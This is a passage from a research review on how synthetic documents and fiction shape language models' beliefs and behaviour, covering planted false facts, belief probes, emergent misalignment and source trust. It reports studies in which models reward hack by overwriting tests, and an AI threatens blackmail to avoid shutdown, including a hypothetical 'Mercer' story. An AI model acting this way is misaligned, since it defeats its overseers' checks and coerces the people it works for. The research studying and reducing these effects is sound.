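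The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but failed on every claim about events after the model's training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events. For these claims, the researchers found no linear pattern that reliably separated the planted falsehood from real knowledge. Leaving out the planted true claims let the probes also use signs of synthetic text. They then caught more of the claims about earlier events but still missed all those about later ones.

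### A resemblance to hypothetical scenarios

Slocum and colleagues warn against assuming that a model internally disbelieves a planted claim just because a probe can pick the claim out. The probe may be detecting some other difference left by the training documents.

To see what one adversarial probe relied on, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that each respond to a particular kind of text. They examined the 20 features most strongly aligned with or opposed to the probe's direction. Some responded to false statements about geography and history, or to conspiracy theories. Another responded to fanciful "what if" questions, such as how much helium it would take to make an elephant float, and made the probe more likely to classify a claim as a planted falsehood.

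The probe also treated features for what is normal or conventional as evidence of truth. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have been detecting this style rather than disbelief.

The "what if" feature suggests that models may represent some planted claims a little like suppositions, even though the documents presented them as fact. This is weak evidence, because the feature ranked fourteenth out of the 20 and the researchers compared it with the probe's direction, which does not show how strongly the feature responded to the planted claims themselves.

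Sutradhar and Roger looked for disbelief in another way, using a tool called a Jacobian lens that translates activations from the middle of a model into words. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's readings while a model processed an answer that relied on a false claim. These words appeared often for the original Qwen3-8B. For a finetuned copy, they appeared rarely with the false claim it had been taught but still often with other false claims. When a model would not give the false answer itself, the researchers had it process another model's answer, which makes the comparison less direct. The pattern was similar when they took readings from the prompt alone.

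### Would pretraining have the same effect?

These experiments concentrate on one claim more heavily than pretraining ever does, and this has side effects. Slocum and colleagues planted the claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous approval. Its approval was actually controversial. After training on the synthetic documents alone, the model brought the drug up where it did not belong. When asked for help with a novel about a drug salesperson, it suggested a scene in which a character reviews Relyvrio results showing a 37% reduction in functional decline. It used the same figure in an answer about how regulators assess drugs for rare diseases.

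*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that such training can also alter a model's activations on unrelated text. The researchers studied 33 narrowly finetuned models, 20 of them made with synthetic documents. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model before and after finetuning, and averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens. For a small model trained on the false baking advice, this average translated into words such as "Culinary". When they amplified the change, added it to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about a method for baking cakes.

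The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The researchers suspect overfitting, in which the model becomes biased toward a subject in all contexts because every training document shares it. They warn that narrowly finetuned models may therefore be poor stand-ins for models trained more broadly.

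Slocum and colleagues accept that their method makes a planted claim too prominent, but they distinguish prominence from belief. Adding ordinary web pages and the short tag made their models mention the claim much less often, while weakening their belief in it only a little. The models still mentioned it somewhat more than the original model did. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that mixing in unrelated text removed most of the traces of finetuning, but sometimes the model learned the intended claim less well.

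Two experiments by Wang and colleagues answer parts of the objection. In one, they finetuned models on either real or synthetic articles about true recent events, using the same number of tokens. The models learned the events about as well from the synthetic articles as from the real ones, so artificial writing does not seem to explain the results. However, both sets of articles were narrow. In the other, further finetuning on mathematical reasoning did not weaken the planted beliefs, which suggests that unrelated training does not quickly erase them.

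Neither experiment reproduces the mix of competing claims in a pretraining corpus. A model in pretraining sees many correct recipes alongside any false ones, but the synthetic documents all agreed, and the rewriting step removed statements of the true fact. Llama had learned about 350°F earlier, but almost nothing in finetuning reinforced it. The experiments therefore show how deeply a model can hold a claim that goes largely unopposed during its latest training, and are weaker evidence about a false figure scattered among accurate ones.

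### Effects on a model's general sense of truth

Planting one falsehood made models more likely to mistake invented names for real ones in the real-or-fictional test. It may also make them worse at telling true statements from false ones on other subjects. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested this with two small Llama 3 models and three planted stories: the baking advice, a new dwarf planet, and a world in which the results of mathematical expressions depend on location. A truth probe scored 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games." The table gives the average score for true statements minus the average for false ones, so perfect separation would be 1.

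| Finetuned on | Model with 3 billion weights | Model with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| False baking advice | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| An invented dwarf planet | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics that varies by location | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | Not tested | 0.88 |
| Conversations with a helpful assistant | Not tested | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | Not tested | 0.75 |

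All three stories reduced the separation. In the larger model, this was mainly because the average score for true statements fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83. In the smaller one, false statements scored higher. Retraining the probe on the finetuned models did not remove the effect, so an outdated probe does not explain it.

The mathematics problems reduced the separation by 0.13, almost as much as the average of 0.15 for the false stories in the same model. This casts doubt on the author's conclusion that false claims in particular reduce it. The change of subject and style alone may cause much of the loss. A better control would be synthetic documents of the same kind about a true claim, which the experiment did not include.

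The probe also measured belief in the planted claims. For the baking advice, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.80 in the smaller model, but only from 0.09 to 0.47 in the larger one, which is too close to the midpoint to indicate either belief or disbelief. The claim about a dwarf planet started at 0.85 in the larger model and rose by only 0.09, but ended much higher than the baking advice. The author found that beliefs with extreme starting scores often changed the most, and argues that a model's confidence does not make a belief stable. This does not conflict with the finding by Slocum and colleagues that implausible claims are harder to plant, because a claim's score can rise a lot and still be too low to indicate belief.

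## How absorbed claims and stories affect other answers and behaviour

A model that has absorbed the bakery's 120 loaves could use the number to answer a different question, such as how much flour to order. Slocum and colleagues found that models do use planted claims in rough estimates like this. This is called out-of-context reasoning, because the claim comes from training and not from the prompt. The same process can also change how a model behaves, and stories matter as much as false figures in causing such changes.

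### A chatbot that answers in German

Suppose a model is trained on the statements that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot named Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. Later, a prompt asks in English how Latent's chatbot would reply to "What's the weather like today?" The prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German. To reply correctly, the model has to connect the two statements and write in German.

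Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, based an experiment on this example. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit, such as answering incorrectly or replying to the name of a country with its dialling code. The training text described these habits but gave no examples of them. In the test, the models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

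The researchers first finetuned GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on 300 identical copies of each description. It then followed the right habit in at most 6% of its answers, compared with 2% before finetuning, a difference they attributed to noise. With 300 different wordings of each description, the figure rose to 17%. O'Neill and colleagues later found the same advantage for varied text.

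The task was harder when the prompt named only the company, as in the Pangolin example, because the model had to combine two documents, and the best score was 9%. Larger models did better on both versions. Even the smallest models could learn to recall a chatbot's description when asked, but they were worse at acting on it.

A weak effect of this kind can grow if later training rewards it. Berglund and colleagues took a model with 7 billion weights that had been trained on the descriptions, and taught it to write film reviews using reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score highly. A positive review scored up to one point, and any reply in German scored ten more. The prompt was in English and gave no hint of the bonus. After 500 steps, 88% of the model's replies were in German. A control model trained on the same text without the descriptions of Pangolin never learned to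 reply in German.

### When statements and examples disagree

Training text can contain statements about a subject that conflict with examples of it. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, imagine a model writing a weather report for London in 2050. The model will give today's temperatures if it follows the pattern of old reports, but higher ones if it uses scientific papers about climate change.

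They tested simpler conflicts by finetuning models on examples that followed a pattern, together with statements that predicted an exception to it. They compared these models with others that saw only the examples, using this measure:

effect = log(P(stated outcome) / P(other outcome)) with the statements − the same quantity without them

In one experiment, the examples showed Llama 2 refusing questions about injured body parts but helping with broken objects. The statements told chatbots to answer questions about certain other body parts, such as toes. The average effect was 0.58, which would raise a 1% chance of helping to just under 2%, although the paper gives 3%.

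Another experiment in *Tell, don't show* used short profiles of teachers as examples. In these profiles, 80% of teachers in European countries were men and 80% in African countries were women, or the other way round. The statements described a country missing from the profiles, such as Italy, as having almost only female teachers. The last column of the table shows the probability each effect would produce in a model that would otherwise have given the stated outcome a 20% chance.

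| Model | Weights | Effect | 20% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.4 billion | 0.31 | 25% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 23% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.52 | 30% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1.46 | 52% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.99 | 40% |

The smallest GPT-3 model has 330 million weights, according to the paper's abstract. The largest is about 500 times bigger, yet the effect grew only from 0.31 in the smallest to 0.52 in the largest. The smaller Llama 2 model showed almost three times the effect of the largest GPT-3, so something other than size must matter, perhaps the original training or the finetuning method. Meinke and Evans describe the influence of statements as small, which fits GPT-3 better than Llama 2.

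Word association could explain such results, since "Italy" and "female" appear together in some of the statements. To check this, the researchers replaced "male" and "female" in the statements with words such as "men" and "women". They also tried prompts that named a capital city instead of the country. For the largest GPT-3, the effect fell to 0.35 with the changed words and 0.31 with the cities, so association may explain part of the original effect but not all of it.

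The researchers also tested weather reports, though not real forecasts. Statements that a particular month was rainy or sunny had an average effect of 0.34, enough to raise a 20% chance of rain to 26%. When they used years instead of months, which is closer to the London example, they found no effect in four runs.

*Taken out of context* had trained models on descriptions without examples. Later experiments did the reverse and found that examples alone can have broad effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, researchers finetuned a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it began to act as if it were living in the 19th century. In others, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, made models behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent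 misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the intentions of a model's developers or users, for instance by deceiving them.

### How one odd text spreads, and two ways to limit it

A claim can also affect what a model writes about logically unrelated subjects. After Sun and colleagues trained models on the text linking joy with vermilion, it affected what the models wrote about sand. The link between a keyword's improbability and its spread was much weaker when the researchers put the texts in the prompt instead of training on them.

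They tested two remedies. One, which they call stepping stones, rewrites the text so that intermediate ideas lead up to the surprising keyword. In an invented example, a text might connect joy first with warm colours, then with bright reds and finally with vermilion, by then less surprising. The researchers applied this to the 48 texts that had spread most. The median reduction in spread was 75% for Google's PaLM 2 and 50% for Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. In PaLM 2, stepping stones worked better than rewording the text or spelling out its logical consequences. The result supports the idea that improbability causes the spread, because the rewriting made the keyword more probable without changing the claim.

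The other remedy changes the training step. Each step alters some weights much more than others, and earlier research had suggested that the largest changes matter most. When Sun and colleagues kept only the largest 15% of changes, the model learned the text and the keyword still spread. When they instead discarded the largest 8%, PaLM 2 still learned the text, but the spread typically fell by 96%. The model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. The researchers could not explain why this works.

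Both remedies limit where a claim turns up, but the model still learns it. Neither depends on whether the claim is true, so they would presumably restrict a surprising fact as much as a surprising falsehood.

### Believing a story and copying its characters

A model might be trained on a novel in which an AI called Mercer blackmails an engineer to avoid being switched off. If the model takes the story as fact, it might answer a user's questions as if Mercer existed and the blackmail really happened. A model could also correctly describe Mercer as fictional and still imitate the character by resorting to blackmail when it faces a similar threat. The words "a novel" on the cover could help prevent the factual error but do nothing to prevent the imitation.

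Learning to predict text may plausibly lead a model to imitate writers, because some idea of who is writing makes it easier to predict what comes next. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a "persona" as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents, and describes a common hypothesis that later training builds a chatbot's persona from fragments of many speakers. In Anthropic's *persona selection model*, an account of how chatbots acquire a character, the characters that a model learns to simulate include fictional people and science fiction robots.

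Some cases fall between belief and imitation. After training on many novels in which AIs resist being switched off, a model might conclude that real AIs tend to do the same. This is a belief about the world, but a model that has been told it is an AI can also take it as a guide to how to act. Experiments that measure only behaviour cannot distinguish a model acting on this belief from one imitating the characters.

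### Pretraining with good and bad AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training text about AI changes how a model behaves when told it is an AI. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary text, mostly from the web, and the second from the same text with most documents about AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus machine-written documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The machine-written documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots.

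The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, the model has to design its successor and decide whether the successor should serve its developers' goals or the model's own. The researchers had generated thousands of documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. They generated none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

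| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, which carried over fully to the other questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. The score of 51% is so close to the 50% expected from random choice that it may not show a preference for misbehaviour, and the documents with bad examples made no difference on the other questions.

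The model trained on little text about AI provides better evidence that existing text makes models less aligned. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as fictional villains such as HAL 9000, so this comparison can't show how much of the harm comes from fiction. The researchers could also afford only one training run for each kind of text.

Tice and colleagues did not ask the models whether the events in the documents had happened. Their results therefore show a change in what a model does when told it is an AI. This change could come from imitation or from a belief about how AIs usually behave.

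### Documents about reward hacking

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, gives a clearer example of a model acting on a claim. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as when a programming model overwrites the tests that check its code. The researchers generated one set of documents about a world in which Claude always reward hacks when it can, and another about a world in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it, so the models had no examples to copy. Both sets used terms related to AI and reward hacking about equally often, so the topic alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the models trained on them.

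| Model | Before the documents | After "Claude always reward hacks" | After "Claude never reward hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The table shows how often the models reward hacked in tasks such as reviewing a phone or planning a social media campaign. Some of the criteria were loose, so a description of a painting, for example, could count as a hack if its language was too pretentious. Two smaller models in the series did not fit the pattern. One did not reward hack more after the first set of documents, and the other did not reward hack less after the second.

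Overwriting tests is easier to judge, and it was very rare. After a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers, Haiku tried to overwrite tests in 0.09% of programming tasks if it had been trained on documents saying that Claude always reward hacks, compared with 0.02% without any documents.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they had absorbed the claims themselves. In the largest model, the share of answers with reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the first set of documents, and from 0.5% to 2.2% after the second. Hu and colleagues think the second increase happened because some documents in that set argued that following the user's wishes is the best way to earn reward. Of the experiments on AI behaviour in this section, this one comes closest to showing a model taking a made-up description as fact and acting on it.

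### Stories that are clearly fiction

Other researchers at Anthropic used stories that a model had no reason to take as fact. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in certain tests. In one, an AI reads company emails showing that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier versions of Claude sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

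The researchers suspected that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. In a similar test about sabotage, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They therefore generated clearly fictional stories about AIs that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chat transcripts, reduced misbehaviour compared with training on the transcripts alone.

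In a larger experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories to other documents about Claude's principles. Many showed an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation or setting reasonable limits, and narrated its thoughts. Adding the stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with using the documents alone. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The researchers do not know which features of the stories matter, and any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work as well.

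A model could learn from these stories without believing that any of the events happened, so imitation explains the results better than false belief does. The results could also reflect a change in how the model expects AIs to behave, which is how Kutasov and colleagues describe the effect.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) rules out that explanation by using stories with only human characters. The researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person seeking advice becomes insulting and the adviser starts giving subtly harmful suggestions. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. When the training stories included no such scenes, the rate after an insult was 0.9%.

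Kimi K2.6, another model the researchers trained, also picked up preferences that no character had expressed in words. They trained it on stories in which the narrator described an adviser's body language. In one, the adviser's fingers pause at the mention of a spreadsheet, though the advice that follows is friendly and correct. After these stories, the model chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16% of the time. It did so 43% of the time after stories with neutral narration, and 66% after stories about advisers who seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

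The model copied some characters more than others. Helpful and dismissive advisers had different odd habits, such as talking about bees or crows when told not to do something. The model adopted the helpful adviser's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive adviser's in about 10%. When instructed to be dismissive, the model reversed this preference, so it had learned both habits and used the one that suited its current role.

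This is the clearest case of imitation, because the models took on human characters' traits while still identifying as AIs. In most of these experiments, however, the models learned to write stories that a user had asked for, and writing a story is more like playing its characters than reading a novel is. The preference for similar characters also appeared in a model trained on the stories as plain documents.

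### How far later training removes the effect

Later training often weakens what a model has absorbed. When Hu and colleagues gave Haiku more realistic training as an assistant, it stopped, or almost stopped, trying to overwrite tests, and most of the added deception disappeared. Milder effects, such as telling users what they want to hear about politics, persisted after some kinds of training but not others.

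In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, the effects of good examples lasted better through later training than those of bad examples. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given examples of well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model given ordinary text. The model given examples of badly behaved AIs also ended up more aligned than the one given ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

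Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents about the constitution also persisted through reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a trading world in which a dispatcher chooses a crew for each voyage. They trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then finetuned both groups on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

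The researchers then replaced 164 of the finetuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, and these few direct examples outweighed a much larger amount of description. Models that had read about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time, and the other group chose profit only 46% of the time.

The charter had seven rules. When the examples demonstrated only five, a model that had read the documents followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for one that had not. The gain was smaller if the documents described those two rules but never showed a dispatcher following them.

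The evidence also conflicts on whether documents can stop emergent misalignment. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that they could eliminate it with documents that separated reward hacking from other bad behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried a similar approach with Llama 3.3 70B, using about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model still became misaligned after learning to reward hack. The studies used different models and documents, and either could explain the conflicting results.

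A model can also retain what it has read but stop acting on it. After the conflicting examples, the models in the dispatcher experiment could still recite the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. Baines and colleagues also trained a Gemma model with reinforcement learning on cases where the charter and profit agreed. That model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then chose the more profitable crew.

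## Whether models learn which documents to trust

A language model might learn to trust some sources more than others, much as a reader who has caught a newspaper in several errors doubts its next story. "Trust" here means only that the model learns more from new text by one source than by another. This could happen if statements from one source keep agreeing with the rest of the training data while statements from the other keep conflicting with it. A model that also learned less from exercises and stories would have some protection against absorbing the bakery's 120 loaves as fact, even if its developers never deliberately tagged such text.

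### Two meaningless tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with tags made of random characters, so that nothing in a tag itself indicated whether to trust it. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and replaced most of the names in a list of 4,000 famous people with meaningless aliases. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and the person it stood for, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Questions about the alias, such as "What did xyz do?" (answer: "Queen"), were separate training texts.

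In the first stage, the researchers finetuned the model on definitions linking aliases to people, together with questions and answers about those aliases. A helpful tag always came before correct definitions, where the answers about the alias fitted the person named. A misleading tag always came before wrong ones, which might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers about "abc" described somebody else. No text stated which tag was reliable, and the only evidence was how well the definitions matched answers in other texts.

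In the second stage, the researchers finetuned the same model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, without questions or answers. This stage did not show whether the new definitions were right, so treating the tags differently could not improve the model's training score. They then asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition.

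The model did better on aliases whose definitions had the helpful tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences, averaged over 20 runs with different tags and aliases, as small but significant. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although accuracy was lower overall. During training, the model had predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it had not skipped those with the misleading tag, but it used them less when answering questions.

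The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit because they did not design the training method to produce it.

The second stage also included definitions with a tag the model had never seen. On the direct question about names, the model did better with these than with definitions that had the helpful tag. The researchers could not explain this result. The model may have learned to distrust the misleading tag more than it learned to trust the helpful one. When they combined the two stages, the model did better with the helpful tag than with the unfamiliar one.

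### What makes the effect stronger

The gap grew as the tags became more reliable. When each tag came before correct definitions only half the time, the model ignored the tags. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the helpful tag more than correct ones with the misleading tag, even though answers in its training data contradicted the wrong definitions. A source's good record can therefore lead a model to accept its occasional errors.

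Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger models. This may be partly because the test requires background knowledge. A model can't detect that an answer conflicts with "Socrates" unless it has already learned something about Socrates. The effect does not depend on training on web text, since it also appeared, weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on aliases for numbers, and in a network that classified images.

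The gap also shrank as the researchers put more texts into each batch. It effectively disappeared when a single batch held almost the whole dataset, but the model also became less accurate overall, which makes this result hard to interpret.

Berglund and colleagues found a much clearer preference when two sources contradicted each other. They finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included a description with no source, which matched one outlet's version. The researchers then asked the model to recall what the other 20 chatbots did.

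| Unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model followed it in 92% of answers, so the model did more than match the outlet's accuracy. This test measured only recall. The researchers also asked the model to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet had described, but their early results were inconclusive.

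### Three explanations for the tags

Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered three explanations. One concerns gradients, which are the directions in which a training text pushes the weights. If a definition and a question about the same alias push the weights in similar directions, training on the definition also improves the answer. For each tag, the researchers measured the average of

cos(∇ definition, ∇ question and answer)

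where ∇ is the gradient and a cosine of 1 means that both texts push in exactly the same direction. They did this after the first stage, before the model had seen the new definitions. The average was higher for definitions with the helpful tag. In terms of Ren's formula, the first stage had apparently raised K, the similarity between a definition and the questions it could help answer, for one tag more than for the other. It remains unclear why training does this. Small batches are known to favour aligned gradients, which fits the effect of batch size, but the general loss of accuracy with large batches weakens that evidence.

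Another explanation is that the model stores the two kinds of definition in slightly different places and learns to retrieve mainly from one of them. To test a simple version of this, the researchers trained a classifier on the model's activations from when it answered a question about an alias. The classifier could not tell which tag had come with the alias's definition, so the model probably does not retrieve the tag and then use it to judge the definition. If trust works this way more generally, it takes effect during training, and asking a model later where it read something may not reveal whether it learned to trust that source.

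The last explanation is that the tags acquire meanings, such as "is" and "is not". The researchers tried those words as tags, without the first stage. Questions about the name behind an alias showed that the model had absorbed the "is" statements better, but questions about details such as the person's country did not. Even words with a clear meaning from pretraining therefore only partly affected what the model learned. The researchers consider this explanation a useful interpretation, but one that would not have predicted their results.

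### When most of the text is junk

A source can also be a poor guide because it contains little worth remembering. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied this in *Physics of Language Models* by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people and calculating how many bits of knowledge each model stored. When the training data contained no junk and each fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about one bit per weight.

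They then made seven-eighths of the training text junk: biographies of 100 million other people. Most of these people never appeared more than once, so the models learned almost nothing about them, but the junk greatly reduced what the models learned from the useful biographies. In another test, the researchers put the same special token in front of every useful biography, like putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. The table compares how much knowledge these models stored with how much was stored by models trained without junk on 100 appearances of each fact.

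| Appearances of each useful fact | Knowledge stored with junk | With junk and the token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times less | 2 times less |
| 300 | 3 times less | The same |
| 600 | 1.5 times less | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times less | Not reported |

By these figures, a model with 100 million weights would store about 100 million bits without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with both junk and the token. Nobody told the models what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can detect which sites are rich in knowledge and learn more from them.

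This is a different kind of trust from the one in the experiment with aliases. The junk biographies were as true as the useful ones, but each appeared less often. When the junk described the same 1,000 people over and over, it did no harm, even without the token. The token therefore marked text whose facts would come up again. False claims can also recur, so a stock exercise that appears in hundreds of textbooks would count as useful by this standard.

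In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put the website's name before each page during most of a model's pretraining on real web text. Averaged over ten standard tests, the model did as well as one trained on 50% more text without the names. They conclude from tests with scrambled addresses that the names help mainly by grouping pages from the same source, so the result doesn't show that the model learned which sites were accurate.

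In another test, adding the name of a trivia website to common-sense questions raised the model's accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9%, while adding the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. The model may have associated the trivia site with correct answers, or simply with quizzes.

### How a false opening changes what follows

Most pretraining text is not labeled with its source, so, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out, a model has to distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. Ravfogel and colleagues' small artificial model shows that language models could also use the statements themselves.

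Each text in the artificial world has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both attributes are correct in a fraction ρ of the texts and random in the rest. A model that has memorised the correct attributes can check the first one and use the result to predict the last. It should give a high probability to "British" after "France, Paris, Churchill", but spread its probability over all the attributes after "France, Oslo, Churchill".

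If there are many possible attributes, the average saving from this check, in bits per prediction, approaches

H(ρ) = − ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

When 80% of the texts are true, the saving is 0.72 bits. At 99% it is only 0.08 bits, but training still produced the check. In that experiment, the model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but it took about 7,500 to develop an internal signal that separated true texts from false ones. Until then, it confidently predicted the correct attribute even after a false opening.

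The simplest version of the model does the check by giving opposite signs to the attribute it has memorised for France and the one it has just read, then adding them. The two largely cancel out if they match, but both remain if they differ. A later step rescales the total to a fixed size, so anything left over from France reduces Churchill's share. The prediction for Churchill is therefore sharper after a true opening than after a false one.

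Ravfogel and colleagues found the corresponding behaviour in Llama 3 8B, using sentences about the languages people speak. The correct ending of a sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. When they shifted the model's activations in the direction that separates true statements from false ones, the correct ending tended to become more probable again. So an ordinary model does respond to falsehoods that appear earlier in a text, though it may not use the same mechanism as the artificial one.

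These results show what a model predicts while reading, but they don't directly measure how much it learns from an unreliable text. Ren's formula suggests a link between the two, though this is an inference that Ravfogel and colleagues did not test. Under the formula, a training step pushes an alternative down harder the more probable it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 but the word in the text is "Oslo". The step pushes "Paris" down with a strength of 0.95, but if earlier falsehoods in the text had already lowered its probability to 0.20, the strength would be only 0.20. Detecting an unreliable text could therefore protect what the model has already learned, although it would not stop "Oslo" from becoming more likely.

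The false attributes in this world are random, so they never support each other. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what happens when they do, by training models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

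A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%, showing no preference for the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference. When the errors all followed one false rule, a model with 86 million weights also showed no preference, scoring 48.8%. A different false rule, which affected only the first multiplication in each problem, gave a score of 55.6%, so consistency does not always hide an error. But a model has less evidence that statements are false when they agree with one another, as they do in a long novel or in textbooks that copy the same example.

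### Famous institutions made no difference

The synthetic documents that Slocum and colleagues used to plant false claims also agreed with one another. The researchers wondered whether models would learn more from documents that looked trustworthy, and cite the experiment with tags as a reason to expect it. They had Claude make four altered versions of their finished documents, changing as little else as possible:

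- well-known, credible people and institutions replaced the invented ones
- other believable but invented people and institutions replaced them
- all affiliations and other signs of credibility disappeared
- everyday words replaced technical language

The first three changes did not affect how strongly the models believed the claims. Everyday language weakened belief on some tests, especially the one that describes the real and made-up worlds side by side. Those descriptions are highly technical, so the everyday documents may simply have prepared the models less well for them. The rewriting also made many documents more generic.

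The paper's test of realism, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. Consistency and directness mattered far more than a realistic look, and the target model learned even from documents that it rated as obviously machine-written. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) mentions a benchmark that separates misjudging a source's reliability from failing to act on a correct judgement. The target model's behaviour looks more like the second fault.

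### Whether the findings conflict

The results may differ because only some of the experiments made it useful to learn which sources were reliable. In the experiments with tags and news outlets, the cue helped predict other training data. A model that learned how reliable "TechNews" was could better predict the unsourced descriptions. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, every document supported the same claim, whoever it quoted, so finetuning did not reward attention to the names. This is an inference, since no experiment here varied both the credibility of the names and their track record in the training data.

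It also leaves a difficulty, because the second stage of the experiment with tags did not reward attention to them either. The model had already learned their value in the first stage. Llama could likewise have learned to trust famous institutions during pretraining and applied this to the planted documents. Either it did not do this, or the preference was too weak to show. A famous name inside a document may be a poor cue anyway, because hoaxes and satire also name real universities. With 40,000 documents supporting a claim, a small difference in how much the model learned from each might not have affected the final result.

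A fairer comparison would add a first stage to the credibility test. Researchers could finetune a model on reports from two invented institutes, along with other documents that regularly confirm one institute's reports and contradict the other's. They could then train it on new claims attributed to each institute, using far fewer documents. If the model's belief in the new claims still did not depend on which institute made them, the findings would conflict after all.

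### What this suggests about "suppose that" and "for example"

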